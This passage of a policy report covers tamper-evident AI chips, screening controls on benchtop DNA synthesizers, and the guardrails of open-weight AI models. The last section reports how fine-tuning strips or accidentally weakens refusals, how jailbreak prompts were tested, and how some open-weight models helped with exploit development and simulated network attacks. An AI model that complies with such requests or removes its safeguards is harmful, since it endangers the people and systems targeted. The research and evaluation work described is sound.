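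Inspection could make up for some of that weakness, because an owner who needs thousands of altered chips has to hide the evidence on all of them. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre had been altered, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, provided that the alterations left visible traces. If only 1,000 had been altered, the inspector would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. Tamper-evidence is therefore attractive for an agreement between governments, and Petrie and Aarne's series includes a separate report on using flexHEGs for international treaties. But the inspector has to know where the data centre is and be allowed in. Neither is likely with smuggled chips, and the inspector can usually only visit the place where they were supposed to be.

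## Sequence screening in benchtop DNA synthesizers

Benchtop DNA synthesizers should be easier to track than smuggled AI chips, because the most capable ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and the typical buyer is a university or company that the manufacturer can identify. A synthesizer's instructions are also easier to check than a 3D printer's. DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T, so software can compare a requested sequence with others as text.

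These advantages make synthesizers one of the more promising devices for built-in safety controls, although a control that fails could allow far more harm than a forged banknote causes.

### What the machines can make

A user enters a sequence, loads the machine with chemicals called reagents, and collects the finished DNA some hours later. Laboratories routinely use short strands, for instance as ingredients in virus tests. A machine from the French company DNA Script supplied material for COVID-19 tests.

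A benchtop synthesizer adds one DNA letter at a time, and each addition fails on a small share of the strands. If each addition worked 99.5% of the time, for example, about 55% of the strands would be complete after 120 letters, but fewer than 1% after 1,000. Producing a long gene therefore requires making short strands, joining them and removing the faulty ones, which is hard to automate.

Chemical synthesizers have been on sale since the 1980s, and IFP says they can usually make strands of up to about 50 letters. A newer method uses enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells. It needs fewer hazardous chemicals and can make longer strands. DNA Script's $292,000 SYNTAX STX-200 makes 96 strands at a time, up to 120 letters long. Carter and colleagues gave a limit of 200 letters for 2023 machines, perhaps because they used a different standard of reliability.

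Telesis Bio sells a more expensive machine, the BioXp 9600, for $418,700. In 2024 the machine joined short pieces of DNA but did not make them, although the company had announced plans to add synthesis. Evonetix and Switchback Systems were promising machines that could make whole genes but had not given a price or a release date. Several smaller manufacturers sold machines that could only make DNA strands of fewer than 80 letters, and they had no plans to make strands much longer.

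All of these lengths are far short of a typical pathogen's genome, its complete set of genetic instructions. Most viral genomes have between 10,000 and 200,000 base pairs, according to Carter and colleagues, and bacterial genomes have more than a million. (A base pair is one letter in double-stranded DNA.)

### The 2024 forecasts and the market in 2026

IFP's December 2024 report includes forecasts made with professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They expected the first benchtop machine that can make DNA 5,000 base pairs long to appear in September 2028, with a middle range from August 2027 to May 2030, and the first that can make 10,000 base pairs to appear in July 2030. They expected the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 to cost about $190,000.

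Carter and colleagues had expected faster progress in May 2023. They thought it very likely that machines would make DNA 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs long within two to five years.

In late 2026 no machine that makes gene-length DNA appears to be on general sale. DNA Script is still expanding the market for SYNTAX, and SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* describes a distribution agreement for producing single-stranded DNA in Indian laboratories. The lack of a gene-length machine is consistent with the Metaculus forecast but is a weak test of it, because even the early end of the forecasters' range is still eight months away. The more optimistic half of Carter and colleagues' range has passed without such a machine.

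Weak demand may be a bigger obstacle to the adoption of benchtop synthesizers than technology. Mail-order companies sell DNA close to cost, and some sell it at a loss. One of the forecasters noted that most laboratories can already buy fragments of up to 1,500 base pairs and join them by a simple but inefficient method. A benchtop machine offers speed and privacy, but a laboratory would have to value these highly to spend $300,000 on one.

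The forecasters also expected very few sales. Their central estimate was that manufacturers would sell 92 machines worldwide that could make DNA 1,000 base pairs long, with a middle range of 17 to 297. A regulator could plausibly register and visit 92 machines, but could not do the same for three million 3D printers. Almost none of these DNA synthesizers exist yet, so a rule adopted now could cover nearly all of them from the start.

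However, length has become a less reliable guide to risk. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the nonprofit biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that better methods for assembling genomes from short strands have made screening gene-length DNA an insufficient safeguard by itself. They now want to secure the machines that make short strands too. This is much harder than registering a few dozen advanced machines, because laboratories have been buying short-strand synthesizers for forty years.

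### From request to record

Screening began with mail-order DNA companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, showing that the technology could be misused. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A benchtop machine has to go through the same screening stages as a mail-order company, usually without an employee to review difficult cases.

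The first stage is the request, in which a user logs in and submits a sequence. Ideally, the system knows who the user is as well as which machine they are using. The user's identity matters because the same sequence may be routine from a vaccine researcher but alarming from somebody else.

Software then compares the request with a list of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It has to catch close matches as well as exact ones, since the genes of natural strains differ slightly. But harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives, so accepting loose matches will raise a lot of false alarms.

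AI has made screening harder. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes a 2025 study in which a team led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, and existing screening software missed some of the redesigned versions. The team worked with four DNA suppliers to improve the software before publishing, but significant risks remain, according to the article.

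The same article says that many screening tools reach 95% accuracy and should be mandatory on benchtop machines. If that figure meant that the tools wrongly flagged 5% of harmless sequences, more than 99% of full runs on a SYNTAX machine, which makes up to 96 strands at a time, would contain at least one false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 62% of full runs would. The rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for nine in ten full runs to finish without interruption. At higher rates, a laboratory that bought the machine for its speed would soon lose patience with the screening.

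The third stage is deciding how to respond to a match. A match shouldn't always lead to a refusal, since the user may be one of those vaccine researchers. At a mail-order company, an employee can ask the customer for an explanation and wait for a reply. Benchtop users don't expect to wait, so it makes sense to settle their permissions in advance. IFP suggests that customers who intend to make sequences of concern should specify the use and get permission from a biosafety authority. The screening system could then recognise that permission when a request arrives.

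Finally, the system records the request and the outcome. If scientists later discover that a sequence is dangerous, investigators can search the records to find out who made it. The Arms Control Association's article goes further than most proposals and recommends a central record of every sequence that any benchtop machine makes. Companies would worry a great deal about the security of that record, since information about what a vaccine developer is making could be very valuable to a competitor.

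### On the machine or on a server

The choice between comparing sequences on the machine and on a remote server affects each of these stages. The need for updates is a strong reason to use a server, because its operator can change one database instead of relying on every owner to install the new list.

The list may also be sensitive. Storing the sequences of well-known pathogens on the machine reveals little because they are already public, but a list of newly identified hazards could suggest new threats to a malicious owner. US health department guidance from 2023 says that a machine must not hold its database in an unencrypted or extractable form. A maker could design the machine to erase the list when it detects tampering, as a bank's security module does with its keys, but keeping the list off the machine is simpler.

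Confidentiality is still the best argument for screening on the device, because a sequence that never leaves the laboratory can't leak from an outside server.

A log on the machine is better than nothing, but it belongs to the person whose use it is meant to monitor. The maker or an investigator has to get it from the owner and trust that it is complete. A server's operator has an independent record of the requests the server received. The operator can also consider several requests together, including ones from different machines, whereas a machine working alone has only its own records.

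The server helps most by allowing follow-up, which a fully offline machine can't provide. With remote authorisation, its operator can ask a laboratory's biosafety officer about a strange request the same afternoon, suspend an account or notify the police. Anyone considering misusing the machine then has to worry about being caught after a failed attempt. I think this deterrent is at least as valuable as the refusal, because it discourages people from testing what the screening lets through.

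Remote authorisation also has practical drawbacks. A server failure could halt work in many laboratories at once, so the operator needs backups and a clear promise about response times. The manufacturer may also go out of business, so a laboratory that spent $300,000 on a machine would reasonably want to know who will approve its jobs in ten years.

### How SecureDNA screens a sequence it cannot read

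SecureDNA, a nonprofit foundation in Switzerland, has developed a screening method that hides the customer's sequence from the server and the list of hazards from the customer. The method uses cryptography that lets two parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input secret.

The customer's software first cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, x. It generates a random number, r, and sends x raised to the power r to the servers. The servers can't recover x because they don't have r.

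The servers raise the number they received to the power of a secret key, k, and return the result, which is x raised to the power rk. The customer's software knows r, so it can undo that power to get x raised to the power k. In the form of arithmetic used here, undoing a power is easy for someone who knows it and impractical for anyone else. The software now has a disguised version of the piece that nobody could have made without the servers' help, but it has never learned the key.

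SecureDNA's database contains hazardous sequences disguised with the same key as the customer's piece. The database returns a match if the customer's disguised piece is identical to an entry, because the original pieces must then be the same. Otherwise, the database's operator learns almost nothing about the piece. The key is divided among several servers so that none can disguise or test sequences alone. The system's privacy depends on the organisations running those servers not conspiring.

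This removes much of the confidentiality argument for keeping the comparison on the machine, but the machine must still be trusted to submit the sequence it will actually make and to comply with the result.

This kind of privacy conflicts somewhat with good record-keeping, because a screener that can't read harmless requests can't build the central archive that the Arms Control Association's article recommends. As one compromise, the laboratory or the supplier could keep the full record in encrypted form, and investigators could open it only with legal authority. The matches can't stay private if somebody has to follow them up.

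### Permission for a machine that stays offline

A laboratory that keeps its synthesizer offline can get a server's approval for a sequence and carry the approval to the machine on a hardware token. IFP says SecureDNA has already implemented such a system on benchtop devices.

The approval is a short file, called a certificate, which the server signs with a private key that never leaves the server. The synthesizer verifies the signature with the matching public key, then checks that the approved sequence is the one it has been asked to make.

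A public key can check a signature but can't create one, so the offline machine contains nothing that an owner could extract and use to issue permissions. A certificate can also name one machine and expire after a few days, which limits the harm if somebody loses a token.

Central records are a little less complete than with an online machine, because the server records which jobs it approved but not whether the laboratory ran them. The researcher also has to make a trip for each batch of jobs. This seems a modest burden for a laboratory that has chosen to isolate its equipment, since its staff must already carry their designs in by hand.

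### The US policy of November 2026

The United States had planned to require screening in these machines earlier. In April 2024, the White House published a framework that set conditions for laboratories that receive federal life-science funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Manufacturers would have had to build sequence screening into their benchtop machines from 13 October 2026, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024).

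In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, laboratories and suppliers didn't know which rules to follow, and some organisations stopped implementing the old framework.

The replacement is the November 2026 policy, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Like the old framework, it sets conditions on federal funding. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified companies, called Adherent Suppliers. The health department will publish a list of them in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

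To qualify, a supplier must have every order of 50 or more nucleotides checked by a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by simulating attacks.

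The most important change for benchtop machines is the duty to refuse unauthorised jobs. NTI says the 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines, but its October 2026 requirement would also have made screening compulsory before synthesis. A machine could have met that requirement by screening its own jobs. Under the new requirement, a machine must refuse a job unless an outside party approves it.

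A synthesizer that refuses by default stops working when its owner disconnects it, unless the laboratory qualifies for offline use. The policy allows only limited offline use, under conditions that NIST has verified. Signed permissions on a hardware token would be an obvious way to meet those conditions. Most of the other controls in this report either don't need a connection or stop being enforced without one.

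The policy also specifies who should receive reports of flagged requests, which the federal commenter asked about in 2022. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will standardise the timing and procedures.

The requirements will phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027, a year after the old framework's deadline for benchtop machines. Before then, NIST must write the standards, build the list, and test enough screeners for suppliers to have a choice, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*.

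### Penalties that reach the whole institution

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Private individuals can sue under that law on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a colleague who knows about a violation may have a financial reason to report it.

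These penalties give the owner a reason to protect the control. A university that receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year in federal grants has far more to lose than to gain from a bypass, and it has staff who can check what happens in its laboratories. Buyers of games consoles and 3D printers are under no such pressure. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped found SecureDNA, expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. The extra work is a drawback, but those officers will probably be responsible for much of the policy's effect in practice.

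### Private buyers and older machines

Because the policy relies on federal money, a company, laboratory or individual that receives none can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Under the policy, officials should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI notes that it contains no mechanism for achieving this.

Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems is a nuisance. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to take on the cost, and they can undercut those that do. Esvelt hopes the policy will encourage companies to screen all their customers. Similarly, Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. Both effects seem plausible for large companies. I expect much less from a small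 manufacturer whose customers value privacy most.

The threshold of 50 nucleotides is another compromise. Much routine laboratory work uses strands of around 20 nucleotides, so the threshold spares researchers many unnecessary checks. Esvelt worries that it is too high to stop a determined person. Lowering it would catch more dangerous sequences but also produce more false alarms, because harmless organisms are more likely to share a short sequence with dangerous ones. Joshua and colleagues say that work on screening shorter fragments is under way.

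Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to new machines, so the many benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to.

A voluntary trade-in will appeal most to laboratories that were already going to replace their machines. Owners who want to avoid screening have a strong reason to keep their old machines, which may even become more valuable to them. Buying back a hundred machines at $292,000 each would cost about $29 million, which is not especially expensive by the standards of national security. But the government would first have to find the machines, and the old short-strand ones are probably far more numerous than the new enzymatic ones.

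NSTM-6 is also an executive policy, so a later administration can change it without congressional approval. It already calls for a review at least every four years.

### Two bills in Congress and a European proposal

A law could cover private buyers. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. NTI says major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Such support is unusual for an industry facing new regulation, but it makes sense because these companies already pay for screening and some competitors don't.

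Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would require every synthesis provider that sells to US customers to screen. The bill would also set up a system of audits and adversarial tests, and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers.

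The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced much later, on 31 August 2026, and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives the bill's stated purpose as improving the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", so this bill too would regulate trade rather than attach conditions to grants.

Neither bill is likely to become law in its present form, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The version NTI prefers would cover ordinary DNA suppliers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers, and would apply to sales abroad. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including on sequences designed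 by AI.

That division of labour would keep the system that NSTM-6 creates and extend it to customers the policy can't cover. The two-year review also seems wiser than the policy's four-year minimum, given how much has changed since the 2024 forecasts. For benchtop machines, it matters whether the final bill requires outside authorisation for each job. A law that required only a "screening capability" would cover more buyers than NSTM-6 but could set a weaker standard for the machines.

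The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, covers benchtop synthesizers as well as synthetic DNA. Companies that supply either in the European Union would have to check that customers have a legitimate need and report suspicious transactions, regardless of who funds the research. The proposal is closer to the two American bills than to NSTM-6. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and much of its practical effect will depend on later technical rules.

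If EU and US rules both covered private sales, a manufacturer would have little reason to design an unscreened machine for the rest of the world. But if their requirements were incompatible, a small company would have to pass two sets of tests. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with international ISO standards, which would help prevent that.

### Checks on buyers, resale and reagents

Some of the most useful controls on a benchtop synthesizer are outside the machine, starting with checks on the buyer. Manufacturers should verify the individual and the institution, and confirm that the institution will help keep the machine away from unauthorised users, according to guidance summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Carter and colleagues recommend continuing to verify users after the sale.

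IFP proposes that an independent body certify that each synthesizer model meets basic security standards before it can be sold, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices. Certification would have been valuable for 3D printers too, but it is more practical for synthesizers because there are so few models to test.

The United States and the other members of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, require export licences for synthesizers that can make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs. Most current synthesizers are below that limit, and the rules don't apply to domestic sales. IFP reports that manufacturers have unwittingly broken the rules.

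Resale is harder to control because the manufacturer may not be involved. The Johns Hopkins guidance recommends that manufacturers track machines that pass to new users. The Arms Control Association's article proposes requiring every sale or transfer to be reported to a government agency. A legal duty to report would give a university a clear procedure when it empties a laboratory. Someone who intends to hide a sale will ignore that duty, but a machine that needs remote authorisation could help to reveal the sale because its new owner still has to log in.

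Controlling reagent sales is the best way to apply safety controls to synthesizers already in use, because every machine needs fresh supplies, including those bought before screening was considered. The Johns Hopkins guidance says that manufacturers should sell proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers, even if nobody checked those customers when they first obtained the machine. A second-hand buyer would therefore be checked when first ordering reagents.

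IFP proposes tracking these supplies as the United States tracks prescription drugs, by recording every transfer between companies. This should work well for machines whose reagents come from a single company, but much less well for older machines that use standard chemicals, which many suppliers sell for other purposes.

Private organisations could also narrow the gap in federal policy. Carter and colleagues suggest that charitable foundations and venture capital firms should require the researchers they fund to buy only from manufacturers that screen, and that journals could ask the same of their authors. These measures would not stop a secretive buyer, but they would give start-ups that need investors and laboratories that need publications a reason to buy from those manufacturers even if Congress does not act.

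### Hostile states and ordinary laboratory users

Critics often object that no machine can withstand a hostile state that owns it, and they are almost certainly right. IFP thinks the first generation of safeguards is also unlikely to stop an advanced attacker with lasting access to the machine, and it defines "advanced" as having a budget of up to $100,000. Many groups much smaller than a state could raise that amount, which is about a third of the price of the SYNTAX.

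The objection matters less than it seems because defeating the safeguards on a commercial benchtop synthesizer would give a state very little that it couldn't already get. A state can employ chemists, build its own equipment and make DNA in its own facilities. Countering state weapons programmes requires other tools, such as treaties, intelligence and deterrence.

Most of the people whom screening could stop have less control over the synthesizer than an owner would. A student in a university laboratory uses the machine but doesn't own it. Colleagues walk past, the university controls the building, and a broken seal or missing log entry may lead to questions. IFP gives the example of a student who can reach the machine only outside working hours. For such a person, a synthesizer is more like a bank's security module in its computer room than a games console at home. Even fairly ordinary protections,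 such as individual accounts, sealed covers and off-site logs, could make a big difference.

This suggests using the controls in the machine to restrain people who work under an institution's supervision, and using checks on purchases, resale and reagents to try to keep the wrong people from becoming owners. Both layers are weakest against a capable group that gets a machine through a front company or an unreported sale, and there is no public evidence of how often they would stop such a group.

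AI may enlarge that group. Joshua and colleagues warn that, because of AI agents, many current screening procedures may be inadequate unless developers improve them. They would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust than they had hoped. They remain optimistic for now, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Because there are so few machines and manufacturers, even a small team could probably achieve a lot.

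On balance, I think the case for making these machines harder to misuse is strong. They are few and expensive, their owners are mostly institutions with a lot to lose, and good screening should inconvenience honest users only occasionally. New York's rules on 3D printers face much less favorable conditions. The benefit of screening is still limited, because Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch, and some people blocked by screening could try one of those. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

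## What happens to an AI model's guardrails once its weights are public

Publishing an AI model's weights moves safety decisions from the developer's servers to a file that the owner can change. The November 2026 policy on DNA synthesis does the opposite, moving a safety decision from the laboratory's own machine to an outside server.

### The layers around a hosted model

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. An input filter, often a smaller AI model trained to spot dangerous requests, may block the message before it reaches the main model. If the message gets through, the main model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If it answers, an output filter may stop the answer from reaching the user.

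The developer can also monitor accounts. A user may split a dangerous project into requests that each look innocent, so the pattern may show up only across many conversations. If the developer notices the pattern, it can close the account.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, divides these protections into two groups in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). "Model-level" safeguards are trained into the weights, and "system-level" safeguards, such as filters, are added around the model. Only the model-level safeguards necessarily come with a download. The best hosted models seem to rely heavily on system-level safeguards, because CAISI had to test versions without them to measure what those models could really do.

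Filters can still be useful after release, but only if the model's owner chooses to use them. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and a business that runs an open-weight chatbot for its customers has good reasons to install them.

Developers can lose the ability to monitor how a model is used, since a model on a private computer need not send them any data. A host can label text and images as AI-generated, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that someone who runs the model locally can leave the labels out.

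The remaining guardrails are the refusals trained into the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove them, so they still affect many people. Whether they can restrain more determined users depends on how refusal training changes a model.

### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including some about viruses or flaws in software. The developer then trains the model to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. This later training changes when the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it.

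*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this separation inside small open-weight models. The researchers took a model that refused harmful requests and fine-tuned it on harmless material, after which it answered many of those requests. The model's internal signal for refusing still grew stronger through successive layers, but a signal for complying now overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

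The altered model could still detect harmful requests, but the further training had disrupted the last step, which turns detection into refusal. This makes accidental damage easy to repair. Ten examples of proper refusals were enough to bring the share of harmful requests that the models answered back to zero.

Refusals are about as easy to remove as to restore. In their risk management framework, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI say that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

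The framework also cites evidence that the problem grows with the size of the model. A larger model generally contains more knowledge, so removing its refusals exposes more. A developer who doesn't want owners to have a capability therefore has to keep it out of the weights. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights of its latest model, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

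### Harmless training can weaken refusals by accident

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data could unintentionally weaken its refusals. Newer models have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, first giving some of them extra refusal training on 10,000 examples to see whether it would help. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples of instructions and answers, gave each a standard set of harmful requests, and had another AI model judge the responses.

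| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | After | General knowledge score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1, extra refusal training | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, extra refusal training | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

The extra training made the models refuse everything at first but did not prevent the collapse. The worst result was in a version of Llama given less of this training, which went from answering no harmful requests to answering 85.7% of them. General knowledge declined much less, especially in Qwen, but Llama still lost about 14 points, so this kind of accident can also substantially damage a model's other abilities.

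Even when the researchers chose the training examples least likely to conflict with refusals, Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests. A popular, lighter form of fine-tuning limits how far training can change the model. With this method, the standard Llama answered only 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that training two small models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their refusals, although less than training on harmful material did.

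A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore give its customers a much less safe chatbot without realising it. To prevent this, the firm can test whether the model still refuses harmful requests after each round of fine-tuning and repair the refusals if necessary, which seems to be cheap. Many small firms probably don't know they need to. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Guo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the largest models are as fragile.

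Some developers let customers fine-tune models hosted on the developer's servers, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies weakened safeguards this way. The developer still holds the altered model, though, and can test it before letting anyone use it.

### Official evaluations of recent open-weight models

Government testers have examined several open-weight models in 2026, usually with their trained refusals intact. CAISI's July assessment covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters, much as a private owner might.

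The testers gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious purpose. They then repeated the requests with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both with and without the jailbreaks. But it never refused when they gave it ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

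The framing probably explains much of the difference. The longer tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and security professionals do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is. Someone who intends harm can also leave out the purpose. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because its testers used only prompts and did not alter the weights. A good refusal score is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled owner could get from the model.

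AISI's researchers tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and reported that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but only briefly. According to an article in Just Security, one of DeepSeek's models never refused when CAISI's testers asked it to help with hacking or online fraud.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due for release. One test was a simulated attack on a small company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

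The other test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. The top American models gained the most serious kind of control over the software in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

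These comparisons could understate how useful open-weight models are to someone who wants to misuse them. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For someone planning an attack, a weaker open-weight model without restrictions could be more useful than a stronger closed model that may block the work and report the account.

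Open-weight models have also improved since July. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October experiment with GLM-5.3. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### Why nobody can recall or patch a release

When Nintendo learned of the flaw in the Switch, it could at least fix the consoles it had not yet made. An AI developer can similarly release a safer model, but the old file still works, and someone who downloaded it for its weak guardrails has no reason to replace it.

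Even honest owners may not update to a corrected model. The risk management framework notes that a fix helps only if the businesses using the model choose to adopt it. Many will have fine-tuned the old weights and would have to repeat that work on the new ones. Until they do, a flaw in one popular model remains in all the products based on it.

A copy of a model's weights doesn't wear out or depend on supplies from the developer. Manufacturers have some influence over old DNA synthesizers because they can control the reagents, but developers have nothing similar for a model that someone already has. The International AI Safety Report also warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for vulnerabilities in similar closed models without being monitored by those models' developers.

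This permanence is part of what makes open-weight models useful. AISI counts it as a benefit that the provider can't change or withdraw a model someone relies on. Owners can also keep confidential data on their own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Defenders need to study attacks, and a hosted model's filters might have blocked some of that work.

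Mistakes in a model are permanent once its weights are public, so the best time to find them is before then. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how people misuse it and retrain it. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot planned only 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, which leaves little time to find and fix problems.

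### What licences and hosting platforms can still do

A developer can release a model's weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Like the licences for DVD players, these licences work best against established companies, which have money and a reputation to lose, and do very little against an anonymous person at home.

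Platforms that distribute weights have more practical power. They can ask people to apply before downloading a model, look for dangerous modified versions and remove them. Casper and colleagues say that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, even though existing copies keep working. Removal is therefore most useful soon after release and against casual misusers, who may not look for another copy.

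The cost of computing provides another opportunity for control, because most people who want to use a very large model will have to pay a company to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. The company running the model can install filters and check its customers. Someone who wants to misuse the model can look for a company that does neither, but would have to trust that company with evidence of the misuse.

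This obstacle is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the best AI models. If that continues, people will be able to run something as capable as Kimi K3 at home by about the middle of 2027, and no company will be able to monitor how they use it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on one general index of AI progress. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the level of the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

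The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing models could be longer.

Other tests give longer lags. In the spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and in June it put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. The lag seems to depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

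The gap also varies by subject. In hacking, AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. The gap in biology may be smaller. Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

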